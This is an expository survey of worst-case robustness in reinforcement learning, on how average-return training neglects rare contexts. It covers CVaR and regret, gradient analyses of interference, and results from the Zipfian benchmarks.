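# Worst-case robustness of reinforcement-learning policies across rare training contexts

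## Contexts, average return and worst-case return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run of the agent from a starting state to a stopping point. The return is the total reward from that run, often with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function.

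Most agents face more than one environment. A walking robot walks on both dry and wet floors, and a drug-scheduling policy doses patients whose tumours grow at different speeds. Training usually mixes these conditions and optimises the average result, so each condition counts in proportion to how often it occurs. A policy can therefore score well overall but fail badly in a condition that was rare in training. Worst-case robustness means keeping the result acceptable in every condition, including rare ones.

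### A family of environments

Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) formalized this mixture of conditions in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. A contextual MDP is a set of contexts and a function that assigns an MDP to each context c. These MDPs share the same states and actions but may differ in transition probabilities and rewards. The motivating example was a website whose visitors differ in age, gender and device. A visitor's type stays fixed throughout the visit and affects how they react to what the site shows.

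Hallak and colleagues let the environment choose each episode's context in any way, even adversarially. Later definitions usually add a probability distribution p(c) over contexts. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) includes this distribution in its definition, where the context acts like the seed or parameter vector that determines a video game level. Many papers also use the word "task". In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning with Measurable Task Representation Learning*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) define the context as the set of parameters and the task as the environment those parameters produce.

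The return a policy can achieve depends on whether it can see the context c. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a minimal example with one hidden bit and two actions, 0 and 1. The reward is 1 if the action differs from the bit and 0 otherwise. A policy that sees the bit can always earn 1, but if it cannot see the bit and both values are equally likely, its average reward cannot exceed one half.

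In most practical cases, the agent has partial information about the context, which it gets from experience. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each prostate cancer patient as a context. Four numbers, covering the initial make-up of the tumour and the growth and competition of its cells, determine how the disease responds to treatment. The policy chooses treatment from the history of monthly blood-marker readings and its own past decisions, without access to those numbers. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (Budhraja, Gangrade and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the policy the true context during training and an estimate of it afterwards. A network that condenses recent history into a vector to estimate the context is called a context encoder.

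A policy can infer its context too late to use it. In *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that must choose which of two boxes to insert a peg into. The nearer box takes only small pegs. The robot can learn how strong its actions are from a few movements, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying a hole, and by then it has already chosen a box.

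### Rare contexts, unseen contexts and domain randomization

A rare context has a small but positive p(c). If ice has a probability of 1%, 10,000 training episodes contain about 100 on ice, and a training method can replay those episodes, weight them more heavily or collect more. An unseen context has no training episodes to replay or reweight, so success there depends on how well the policy generalises.

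Benchmarks often test policies on unseen contexts. In Procgen, a suite of generated video games that Kirk and colleagues use as their running example, the standard protocol is to train on a fixed set of 200 levels and test on the full distribution. Any guarantee for unseen contexts requires an assumption about what stays the same. In *Invariant Policy Learning*, Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) study one-step decision problems and judge a policy by its worst result over all environments, observed or not. They can do so because they assume that a new environment changes the mix of cases but not how the reward depends on the case and the action.

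With few samples, a rare context may never appear in training. Budhraja and colleagues train on 300 sampled contexts, so a context with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of being missed.

Domain randomization is the most common way of producing many contexts. An engineer trains the policy in a simulator that randomly redraws physical or visual parameters, such as friction, mass or lighting, for each episode. Kirk and colleagues describe the hope that a wide enough range of simulated contexts will come closer to the ones the policy meets in reality. The resulting policy does well on average over the draws. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that good average performance guarantees nothing for any particular hard setting. Drawing the parameters uniformly does not remove the problem. If slippery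 values make up 1% of the friction range, the robot still spends only 1% of its episodes on something like ice.

### Four ways to score a policy

Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c, averaged over the chance events within episodes. Take a robot that meets a dry floor 90% of the time, a wet floor 9% of the time and ice 1% of the time, and two policies with these expected returns:

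| | Dry floor (90%) | Wet floor (9%) | Ice (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 100 | 60 | −200 |
| Policy B | 95 | 70 | 40 |
| Best achievable | 100 | 70 | 50 |

The average-case objective weights each context by its probability:

Average(π) = Σ p(c) · J(π, c), summed over all contexts c

Policy A scores 90 + 5.4 − 2 = 93.4 and policy B scores 85.5 + 6.3 + 0.4 = 92.2. A scores higher despite returning −200 on ice, because only one hundredth of that return counts toward the sum.

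The worst-case return ignores the probabilities and keeps the lowest value:

Worst case(π) = min J(π, c), taken over all contexts c

Here A scores −200 and B scores 40. The distribution p(c) now matters only if somebody used it to choose the contexts on the list.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a measure from finance that lies between the two. Rank the contexts from worst to best for the policy in question, go up the ranking until a share α of the probability is used up, and average over that share. In symbols, with q as the lowest return level such that contexts at or below it have a total probability of at least α:

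CVaR(π, α) = (1/α) · [ Σ p(c) · J(π, c) over contexts with J(π, c) < q, plus q · (α − P(J < q)) ]

At α = 10%, the tail consists of all the ice and wet floor. A scores (5.4 − 2)/0.1 = 34 and B scores (6.3 + 0.4)/0.1 = 67. At α = 100% the score is the average, and as α approaches 0 it becomes the minimum. In this example B scores higher than A for every α below 76%, so someone who cares even moderately about the tail would choose B.

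The last term in the formula is easy to omit by mistake. A common shorthand defines CVaR as the mean of all values at or below the quantile q. This is correct for continuous distributions but can fail when a single context has a sizeable probability, as is often the case. At α = 5%, the tail should include the 1% of ice and only four of the nine percentage points of wet floor, which gives A a score of 8. The shorthand includes all nine points and gives 34, the same as at 10%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) worked out the definition that handles such cases in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. Expected shortfall is another name for CVaR, with the sign reversed so that losses are positive.

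*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) explains that CVaR can also be read as the ordinary average under the most damaging change of probabilities that multiplies none of them by more than 1/α. CVaR over contexts is therefore a form of reweighting with a cap on the weights. With α = 10%, an adversary may make any floor up to ten times as frequent. It raises ice to 10% and wet floor to 90%, and reduces dry floor to zero, so policy A's average becomes 54 − 20 = 34, as before.

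Published CVaR figures do not always refer to contexts. *Return Capping* (2025) defines CVaR over the worst share α of trajectories, that is, of single episodes. Suppose that on dry floor the robot falls in 5% of A's runs, earning −90, and stays up in the rest, earning 110, which gives A's average of 100. Suppose also that A's return on each of the other two floors never varies. The worst 5% of all episodes is then one fifth ice runs and four fifths falls on dry floor. Its mean return is −112, against 8 for the worst 5% of contexts. *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes the same mixture for regret, where a tail over all outcomes contains both bad luck within a context and contexts where the policy is poor. Episode-level CVaR suits an operator who suffers from each bad episode, whatever its cause. It is less useful for finding neglected contexts, since a policy could improve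 its episode tail considerably by falling less often on dry floor without getting any better on ice.

Regret, the fourth score, compares the policy with what was possible in each context. If J*(c) is the best expected return that any policy can get in context c, then:

Maximum regret(π) = max [ J*(c) − J(π, c) ], taken over all contexts c

The best achievable return on ice is 50, so A's regret there is 250 and B's is 10. These are also their maximum regrets, because neither policy's regret exceeds 10 on the other floors.

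Regret is useful here because we take its maximum over contexts. Averaging regret over p(c) ranks policies exactly as average return does, because the average of J*(c) is the same for all of them. A's average regret is 3.4 and B's is 4.6, and their average returns differ by the same 1.2. A policy with an average regret of ε can have a regret as large as ε/p(c) in a single context. For example, an average regret of 2.5 points allows a regret of 250 points on a floor with a probability of 1%.

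Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved this as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and training can end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If mazes that distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner" make up a share of training no larger than ε, some policy that always heads for the corner meets that standard. By contrast, if a policy can see the maze and its maximum regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average return stays within ε of the best under any later mix of the same mazes.

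Calculating regret requires knowing J*(c), or at least a decent substitute. Budhraja and colleagues use as their reference a policy that receives the true context, and divide the shortfall by the size of that policy's return. On one version of a simulated moon landing, with varying sideways gravity, their method's return in the worst context tested was 24% lower than the reference policy's, a regret of 0.24. When the context is hidden, part of any such gap may be unavoidable. In Biedenkapp's one-bit example, no policy can have zero regret for both values of the bit.

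### When the minimum is the right goal

The case for the minimum is strongest where one failure outweighs any number of small gains. For this reason, Xie, Sodhani and colleagues recommend judging safety-critical agents by their worst plausible environment. Hallak and colleagues suggest using the worst case when episodes are too short for the agent to work out which context it is in. The minimum is also useful when p(c) can't be trusted. A has the higher average only when ice is about as rare as it was in training. If ice takes 1.5% of episodes instead of 1%, at the expense of dry floor, B has the higher average as well, and few engineers know the frequency of a rare hazard that precisely.

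The weakness of worst-case return is that it depends on a single context. If we add a staircase that this robot cannot climb, so that every policy returns −300 there, A and B have the same minimum and the score no longer reflects their difference on ice. An adversary that searches for low returns tends to find such cases; in the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, it built mazes whose goal the agent could not reach. Every policy has zero regret on the staircase, so maximum regret still separates A from B, at 250 versus 10. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) prefers regret to raw return for this reason. Dennis and colleagues also prove that minimising maximum regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that returns fall into a band of successes and a band of failures, each narrower than the gap between them.

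Even without impossible contexts, ranking policies by their minimum return can favor an overly cautious one. A policy that shuffles along and returns 41 on every floor ranks above B, whose minimum is 40, even though it gives up more than half the return on dry floor. B ranks first on both CVaR at 10% (67 against 41) and maximum regret (10 against 59). The list of contexts matters just as much. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues warn that too wide a list makes the policy so cautious that it may underperform everywhere, and that too narrow a list may not cover the environment the agent meets.

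The loss in average return from a worst-case objective therefore varies and has to be measured. Biedenkapp describes such a loss as normal, because the policy learns to act very conservatively. In the prostate cancer simulations, however, Xie, Wang and colleagues trained a policy against an adversary that could shift the patient's parameters. This policy lost almost nothing when the disease behaved as the standard model predicted, and it did far better than the others when the disease did not. The evidence comes from a simulator whose parameters are based on the records of 32 patients, but it shows that the loss can be close to zero.

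Robustness lowers average return partly because one fixed behaviour has to serve every context. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where the operator learns the context just before the start and can pick from a few policies prepared in advance. Going from one policy to two gave the largest reduction in maximum regret on every benchmark, and often brought it close to zero. Likewise, a robot policy that recognised the floor and chose the best behaviour for it would return 100, 70 and 50. It would average 96.8 and beat both A and B on every floor and on average.

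## How weighting by frequency slows learning in rare contexts

Most methods for training a neural-network policy are forms of gradient ascent. They estimate how the average return would change with each parameter, then move all the parameters a small step in the direction of steepest increase, called the gradient. How much the policy improves in a rare context depends on what that context contributes to the step.

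The environment draws the context before the policy acts, so p(c) does not depend on the parameters θ. Differentiating the average return term by term gives:

∇Average(θ) = Σ p(c) · ∇J(θ, c), summed over all contexts c

The robot of the earlier example meets dry floor 90 times as often as ice. Its gradient on ice must therefore be 90 times as long as its gradient on dry floor to have the same influence on the step. A small step of size η changes the return in context c by approximately:

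η · [ p(c) · ‖∇J(θ, c)‖² + Σ p(k) · ∇J(θ, k) · ∇J(θ, c), summed over all other contexts k ]

The first term in the bracket is the progress from the context's own episodes, which is proportional to p(c). The sum after it is the effect of learning in other contexts. It is positive where contexts call for similar behaviour (learning to balance on a dry floor helps on a wet one), zero where they use separate parameters, and negative where they push the same parameters in opposite directions.

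A low p(c) can delay learning in the rare context c, put that context at a disadvantage in any conflict with common ones, and leave few episodes from which to estimate ∇J(θ, c).

### Separate parameters: the same optimum, reached later

The delay is easiest to see when contexts share nothing. Suppose each context offers two actions, of which the right one earns 1 and the wrong one 0. Each context has its own logit θ, a number that sets the probability q of the right action through q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The expected return is q, and its derivative with respect to θ is q(1 − q). Under gradient flow, which means following the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, a context with probability p obeys:

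dθ/dt = p · q(1 − q), and therefore dq/dt = p · q²(1 − q)²

Integrating from even odds gives the time needed to reach a success rate q:

t = (1/p) · [ 1/(1 − q) − 1/q + 2 ln(q/(1 − q)) ]

For q = 0.9, the bracket equals 13.3. A context with p = 0.99 reaches q = 0.9 in about 13 time units, and one with p = 0.01 takes about 1,330. At a learning rate of 0.1, those times correspond to roughly 130 and 13,300 updates.

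Weighting by frequency does not change the optimum, since both success rates eventually approach 1, but training usually stops before then. When the common context reaches 99%, after about 110 time units, the rare one is at 57% and the average return is 0.986. Another 1,200 units would bring the rare context to 90% but add only 0.012 to the average. Training therefore looks finished on a plot of average return at 110 units, and an engineer could stop there with a policy that still fails 43% of the time in the rare context.

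A low initial success rate multiplies the delay. A policy that starts at a success rate of 1% instead of 50% takes about 121/p units of time to reach 90%, or 12,100 units at p = 0.01. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with a single context and three actions that pay 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best action started with a probability of 5% and the second best with 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, the policy moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it.

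The scaling with p also holds for problems with many steps. Mei and colleagues show that if a policy has one logit for each state-action pair, each logit's gradient is proportional to the product of three factors: how often the policy visits the state, how likely it is to take the action there, and how much better that action is than the policy's usual behaviour. When a context occurs in only 1% of episodes, the policy visits that context's states less often, which shrinks every gradient that could improve behaviour there.

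### Shared parameters: losing ground before gaining it

Real networks share most of their parameters between contexts, so an update for one context usually affects the others. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyses a minimal case in which two contexts require opposite actions and the policy sees which context it is in. Each context has one parameter of its own, and a third parameter shifts the odds towards the same action in both. Because of this shared parameter, the cosine of the angle between the two contexts' gradients is −½ at every point, so a step along one gradient alone lowers the return in the other context.

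Schaul and colleagues gave the contexts equal weight. With unequal weights, and writing g for q(1 − q) in each context, their equation for the rare context becomes:

dq(rare)/dt = g(rare) · [ 2 · p(rare) · g(rare) − p(common) · g(common) ]

At even odds g is ¼ in both contexts. A context with less than a third of the episodes therefore gets worse from the first step. Solving the equations numerically for p = 0.01 gives these success rates in the rare context:

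| Time units | Separate parameters | Shared action preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 13 | 51% | 19% |
| 110 | 57% | 8% |
| 580 | 78% | 5% |
| 1,330 | 90% | 7% |
| 3,400 | 97% | 90% |

Performance in the rare context begins to recover only after performance in the common one has reached about 99.9%, when the common context's gradient has become small enough for the rare context's gradient to outweigh it. The policy can still represent perfect behaviour in both contexts and eventually learns it, but before that it spends about 2,500 time units doing worse than chance in the rare context.

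### Neglect under equal sampling

Equal frequencies do not always prevent this. In Schaul and colleagues' equations, if two contexts have the same weight but one starts at a success rate of 50% and the other at 10%, the stronger context improves and the weaker one declines. They call this pattern ray interference because their plot of learning paths, with one context's return on each axis, looks a little like a ray fish. It requires both the conflict over shared parameters and an agent that learns from data collected by its own policy. A policy that seldom picks the right action seldom collects the reward that would reinforce it.

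This second ingredient accounts for the factor q in q(1 − q). In supervised learning, a label always supplies the right answer, so the corresponding factor is 1 − q, which is largest where the policy is worst. Schaul and colleagues proved that supervised training on the same two contexts has no plateaus, even though the gradients conflict just as much.

Simulations by Schaul and colleagues were consistent with this. About 20% of runs that learned from their own actions had a plateau, a stretch where the total return rose by no more than 0.00001 per unit of time. Plateaus disappeared when each context had its own network, and also when the agent picked its actions uniformly at random while learning. With eight contexts in conflict, the policy typically learned a few at first and then the rest one at a time, and the plateaus grew exponentially longer. Schaul and colleagues expect the effect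 to be stronger in long episodes, because an agent tends to return to the places where it already finds reward, but they did not test this.

*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) describes the same bias as a weight. A context's gradient is its current success rate times the gradient of the logarithm of that rate. Ordinary policy gradients therefore give more weight to an image that a classifier gets right 99% of the time than to one it gets right half the time, even with unlimited data. The first image's overall gradient can still be smaller, because the gradient of the logarithm shrinks as the success rate rises. In the two-action problem, the product is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and only 0.01 at 99%. The disadvantage is at low success rates. At 1%, the product is also 0.01, although almost everything remains to be learned. Osband's correction increases the relative weight of unlikely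 successes. On a handwritten-digit task where the learner finds out only whether its guess was right, the correction closed about half the gap to training with labels.

A similar pattern appears in language models, many of which are trained with GRPO. This method samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If every sampled answer is wrong, none beats the average and the prompt contributes nothing to learning. In a test with 100 independent contexts, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the weight GRPO gives a context also shrinks to zero as the success rate in that context approaches zero. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter model failed all 32 attempts on more than half the problems in a standard mathematics set.

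Qu and colleagues also tested the conflict by training on 256 hard problems, either alone or mixed with 256 easy ones. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the share of hard problems the model could solve within 32 attempts then levelled off lower than when it trained on hard problems alone. Dilution of the training data alone would explain slower progress better than it explains a lower plateau. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, an unrelated easy problem stalled learning on the hard one. A closely related easy problem did less harm, as expected if the side effects depend on how well the gradients agree. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) likewise attributes a loss of breadth to interference between problems. As training raised accuracy on single attempts, the range of problems the model could solve with many attempts narrowed.

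### A learned preference for the common action

In Schaul and colleagues' bandit, performance in the rare context recovers if training lasts long enough. *Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in which it may never recover. The paper is mainly about training language-model agents to carry lessons from one task to the next, but an appendix uses a two-action problem to explain why the mix of training tasks matters. The learning method is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of each sampled action in proportion to the reward that followed.

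The policy observes a context z, a pair of numbers that is (0.6, 0.4) with probability ρ and (0.4, 0.6) otherwise. The reward is the first number for action 1 and the second for action 2, so action 1 is best in the first context and action 2 in the second. The policy gives action i the logit wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ. The weights w let the policy respond to the context, while the biases b favour an action regardless of context.

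The proof follows the margin in each context, which is the logit of the best action minus the logit of the other. With (0.6, 0.4) as the common pair:

m(common) = 0.6w₁ − 0.4w₂ + b₁ − b₂

m(rare) = −0.4w₁ + 0.6w₂ − b₁ + b₂

The probability of the best action is σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^−m), and the expected reward is 0.4 + 0.2 · [ρ · σ(m(common)) + (1 − ρ) · σ(m(rare))]. Differentiating this with respect to the biases gives their motion under gradient flow:

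db₁/dt = −db₂/dt = 0.2 · [ρ · σ′(m(common)) − (1 − ρ) · σ′(m(rare))]

If all parameters start at zero, σ′ is ¼ in both contexts and b₁ initially grows at a rate of 0.05 · (2ρ − 1). When ρ = ½, that rate is zero and stays zero by symmetry, so only the weights grow and the policy learns to rely entirely on the context. When ρ is larger, the policy starts to become more likely to choose action 1 in both contexts.

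The preference grows quickly because the gap between the biases changes faster than the weights do. At ρ = 0.8 the gap widens by 0.06 per time unit, while the weights change by only 0.02 and −0.01, and the inputs scale their effect down further. The margin in the rare context falls by 0.074 per unit, of which the biases account for 0.06. The two contexts have such similar inputs that the gradients of their margins are almost exactly opposed, with a cosine of −0.98. As a result, the margin in the rarer context falls at first even when that context supplies 49% of the episodes.

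If the parameters can grow without limit, this loss is temporary. Chen and colleagues show that in the long run the margins grow like ln(ρt/125) and ln((1 − ρ)t/125). Both increase without bound, so the policy eventually picks the right action in both contexts, although a bias of b₁ = 0.2 · ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) remains. Reaching that point can take a very long time. In their simulation with ρ = 0.8, the preference for action 1 overrode the rarer context throughout 800,000 updates of 128 samples each.

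Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, can make the collapse permanent. Chen and colleagues calculate the smallest parameters that produce any given pair of margins, and find that the penalty then equals:

(25λ/4) · (m(common) + m(rare))² + (λ/20) · (m(common) − m(rare))²

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay. The sum of the margins measures how differently the policy behaves in the two contexts, and it is zero for a policy that ignores them. The difference between the margins measures the shared preference for action 1. The coefficient on the sum is 125 times the coefficient on the difference, so weight decay penalizes telling the contexts apart much more than preferring one action in both. The proof also rules out a resting point with equal margins for any ρ other than ½, because moving some margin from the rarer context to the more common one would still raise the objective.

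The effect of frequency weighting depends on how imbalanced the contexts are. With λ = 0.0001, policies trained at ρ = 0.4 or 0.6 did almost equally well on every mix of the two contexts. Those trained at 0.3 or below, or at 0.7 or above, strongly favoured one action in both contexts. The policy trained at 0.7 was not optimal even on its own training mix, where always choosing action 1 earns 0.54 and the policy trained on an even mix scores 0.569 after subtracting its penalty. Gradient flow from zero had settled in a poor local optimum. The exact thresholds are specific to this small problem, but the result shows that a policy can fail to learn a rare context even when it can see the context and is able to use it.

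### Contexts the policy cannot tell apart

If the policy can't see the context or work it out, the average-case optimum itself neglects the rare context. Take the two-action problem again, with opposite right actions in the two contexts, and hide which one the policy is in. It can only choose a single probability x of taking the action that suits the common context, so it earns x there and 1 − x in the rare one. At 99% against 1%, its average return is:

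0.99 · x + 0.01 · (1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98 · x

The average return is highest at x = 1, where the policy earns 1 in the common context and 0 in the rare one, for an average of 0.99. The minimax policy, which maximises the worst-case return, tosses a fair coin and earns 0.5 in both. More training cannot help, since the policy that maximises the average is the one that fails in the rare context. Modest reweighting does not help either. With weights of 51% and 49%, x = 1 still gives the best average, and once the rare context's weight exceeds one half, the optimum jumps to x = 0, which earns 0 in the common context.

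Benad, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) extend this reasoning to control problems with many steps in *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*. They call a set of contexts non-overlapping if every policy that ignores the context has a regret of at least some fixed ε > 0 in at least one of them. Each problem still needs an argument that it fits this definition, and they give one for actuator inversion, where a motor may be wired backwards so that the same command produces the opposite motion.

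Let J₊(π) and J₋(π) be the returns of policy π with normal and reversed wiring, and let −π be the policy that issues the opposite of every command π would issue. By symmetry, J₋(π) = J₊(−π). Benad and colleagues assume that a policy and its opposite cannot both do well with the same wiring, so that J₊(π) + J₊(−π) ≤ 2Δ for some number Δ. The average return over the two wirings is therefore at most Δ. The worst-case return is the lower of the two, so it is also at most Δ, however often each wiring occurs in training. The best achievable return J* is the same for both wirings, so every such policy has a regret of at least J* − Δ in one of them. In the hidden two-action problem, J* is 1 and Δ is 0.5, and the coin toss meets the bound exactly.

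The result depends mainly on the assumption about opposites. This assumption is reasonable for a task such as reaching a target, where reversing every command drives the arm away, but it would fail for a task that the agent can complete equally well in either direction. The result also covers only policies that react to the current state without memory. A policy with memory can send a small command, observe which way the arm moves and adjust. In Benad and colleagues' experiments, a policy that inferred its context from recent experience outperformed plain domain randomization by 58% on average in held-out contexts. Where contexts differ only in something like mass or friction, a single policy can often do well in all of them without inferring the context.

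### Few episodes and noisy gradients

The calculations so far used exact gradients. In practice, training estimates them from sampled episodes, and the sample may contain none from the rare context. The probability that a context never appears in N independent episodes is:

(1 − p)^N

A context with p = 0.01 has a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 episodes and a 0.004% chance of not appearing in 1,000. It is therefore unlikely to be absent from a long training run, although 53% of batches of 64 episodes will contain no example of it. Many rare contexts together are a bigger problem. If there are 100 of them with a probability of 0.1% each, about 37 on average will not appear in 1,000 episodes. Where contexts share no parameters, a context that never appears has a gradient of exactly zero, and Mei and colleagues prove that training can then settle on a policy that is not optimal for that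 context.

When rare episodes do appear, noise from all the others can hide their signal. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, formalise this for self-driving cars, where near misses and crashes hold most of the information about safety. Let X be the gradient computed from one sample, treated as a single number, and let ρ be the share of safety-critical samples. They assume that ordinary samples contribute zero to the gradient on average. Averaging X over all n samples then gives an unbiased estimate of the true gradient μ, and so does setting the ordinary samples' contributions to zero and still dividing by n.

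The two estimates have the same mean but different amounts of noise. If the average size of X² is the same in critical and ordinary samples, the variance per sample after removing the ordinary contributions is:

ρ · E[X²] − μ² ≤ ρ · (E[X²] − μ²)

The bracket on the right is the variance with all the data, so keeping the ordinary samples multiplies the variance by at least 1/ρ. If one sample in a million is critical, 1/ρ is a million.

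The true gradient μ also shrinks as ρ falls, because it comes only from critical samples. Under the same assumptions, the number of samples needed to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant is proportional to 1/ρ² with all the data and 1/ρ after filtering. Compared with data consisting only of critical events, ρ = 1% requires about 10,000 times as many samples without filtering and 100 times as many with it. Filtering removes noise but doesn't add critical events, which is one reason to sample rare contexts more often.

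The factor 1/ρ assumes that gradients are equal in size and that the ordinary gradient averages zero, which seldom hold at the same time. Liu and Feng justify equal sizes by the network's random parameters at the start of training. But a car that cannot yet steer has much to learn from ordinary driving, so the ordinary gradient for average return is far from zero at that stage. Later it may average zero, but it has probably also shrunk. The factor is best read as an indication of how bad the noise can get. Even without equal sizes, the proof shows that removing zero-mean ordinary samples never increases the variance.

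Identifying the critical samples is also difficult. Liu and Feng note that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy also needs near misses to learn which actions prevented a crash. Even a recording that ends in a crash may contain long stretches of uneventful driving.

### When the neglect disappears

Frequency has no effect on the final policy under fairly strict conditions. The policy must see the context, or identify it before the choice matters, and it must be able to represent the best behaviour for every context at once. The context is then part of the starting state. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1959 theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus that a single policy is optimal from all starting states. That policy has zero regret in every context and maximises the average return for any p(c).

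Training must also reach that policy. Mei and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent reaches it if the policy has a separate logit for each state and action and every state has a positive starting probability. Their upper bound on the remaining shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of updates, but it contains the inverse of the smallest starting probability, so the guarantee weakens as the rarest state becomes rarer. Agarwal and colleagues' bounds for related gradient methods grow with the square of a mismatch ratio, which compares how often an optimal policy visits a state with how often training starts there. When performance is judged only in a context that made up 1% of training, the ratio can reach 100, which makes the bound 10,000 times as large as it is at a ratio of 1. These bounds describe the worst case, and the actual slowdown in the two-action problem with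 separate logits was a factor of 100.

Part of the delay comes from the choice of optimiser. The natural policy gradient rescales each step according to how much it changes the policy's action probabilities, averaged over the states the policy visits. In the two-action problem, the gradient is p · q(1 − q) and the rescaling divides it by the same quantity, so every logit rises at the same constant speed and every context goes from even odds to 90% in 2.2 time units, whatever its frequency. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that, with exact gradients and a separate logit for each state and action, the method comes within ε of the best return after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, regardless of the mismatch ratio. With sampled data the advantage is less certain, because the rescaling factor for a rare context has to be estimated from the same few episodes as its gradient.

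## What experiments show under skewed and even sampling

The calculations above concern small problems with a handful of parameters. Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Zipfian environments for reinforcement learning*, tested whether full-size agents neglect rare situations too. They built three benchmarks at DeepMind in which a few situations fill most of the training episodes and the rest form a long tail. If x is a situation's rank, with 1 for the most common, its probability follows a power law:

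p(x) = (1/Z) · 1/x^α

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the exponent α sets the skew. At α = 1 the second situation occurs half as often as the first, and at α = 3 an eighth as often. These are called Zipf distributions, after George Zipf, who described one in word frequencies.

### Three benchmarks with a long tail

Zipf's Playroom is a simulated room with three objects and a written instruction that names the one to lift. The objects are drawn from a set of 50 with α = 3. A single draw picks the most common object 83% of the time and one of the ten rarest about once in 11,000. Because the three objects in a room must differ, rare ones appear more often than these odds suggest, but one of those ten is still the target in only about one episode in 1,800. In a harder Playroom task, with α = 2, the agent must put the object in a particular place.

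In Zipf's Gridworld, the agent must find a target object on one of 20 flat maps, each with 20 objects in fixed positions. The choices of map and target each follow a power law with α = 2. Zipf's Labyrinth has 30 tasks in a 3D world, including navigation, memory tests and laser tag, and their frequencies follow a power law with α = 1.

Chan and colleagues scored each trained agent on the training mix, on all situations equally often, and on the rarest 20% alone. Their main agent learned with IMPALA, an algorithm in which many copies of the agent collect experience in parallel to train a single network. Its scores were as follows, with 1 standing for human performance in the Labyrinth and for success in every episode elsewhere:

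| Benchmark | Training mix | All situations equally | Rarest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 0.999 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Playroom, putting | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Gridworld | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Labyrinth | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Labyrinth, order of tasks reversed | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

On the lifting task, training scores ranged from 0.97 to 1.00 across the agents tested, so they showed no sign of a problem. The IMPALA agent still failed with rare objects four times in ten. It had learned something about them, since lifting an object at random would succeed only a third of the time. Its score on all objects is almost as low because five objects account for nearly 99% of the draws, so the other 45 are all rare in the everyday sense. In the rare test, all three objects in the room are rare, whereas in training a rare object nearly always lay beside common ones. An agent that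 found the rare object by ruling out the familiar ones would do worse on this test.

The drop is larger in Gridworld. Its rare test covers the four rarest objects on the four rarest maps, which together make up about one training episode in 18,000. Differences between the tasks probably contribute too. In the Playroom, lifting takes much the same movements for all 50 objects, and only the name and appearance are new. In Gridworld, the agent has to memorise a route to each target, and a route on one map is no use on another.

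In the Labyrinth, the agent scores no lower on the rare tasks than on the average task. The skew is mild, and the six rarest tasks still make up 5.5% of episodes. The average score still falls from 0.55 on the training mix to 0.31 when tasks are weighted equally. It also fell when Chan and colleagues reversed the order so that the rarest task became the most common, which makes it less likely that the common tasks were just easier.

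### Which changes to the agent helped

The most useful addition was a reconstruction loss, which trains the agent to reproduce the current image, and in some versions the instruction, from its internal memory. The agent therefore learns from every frame, even without a reward. Reconstructing both image and instruction raised the score on rare objects from 0.59 to 0.66 for lifting and from 0.49 to 0.58 for putting. The lifting score on all objects hardly changed, so that gain was specific to rare ones. In Gridworld, reconstructing the image raised the rare score from 0.24 to 0.29, but it helped just as much outside the rare cases. In the Labyrinth, it changed the rare scores by at most 0.03. Another self-supervised method, adapted from the image-learning technique BYOL, lowered the rare Gridworld score to 0.03, possibly because Chan and colleagues did not tune it to the task.

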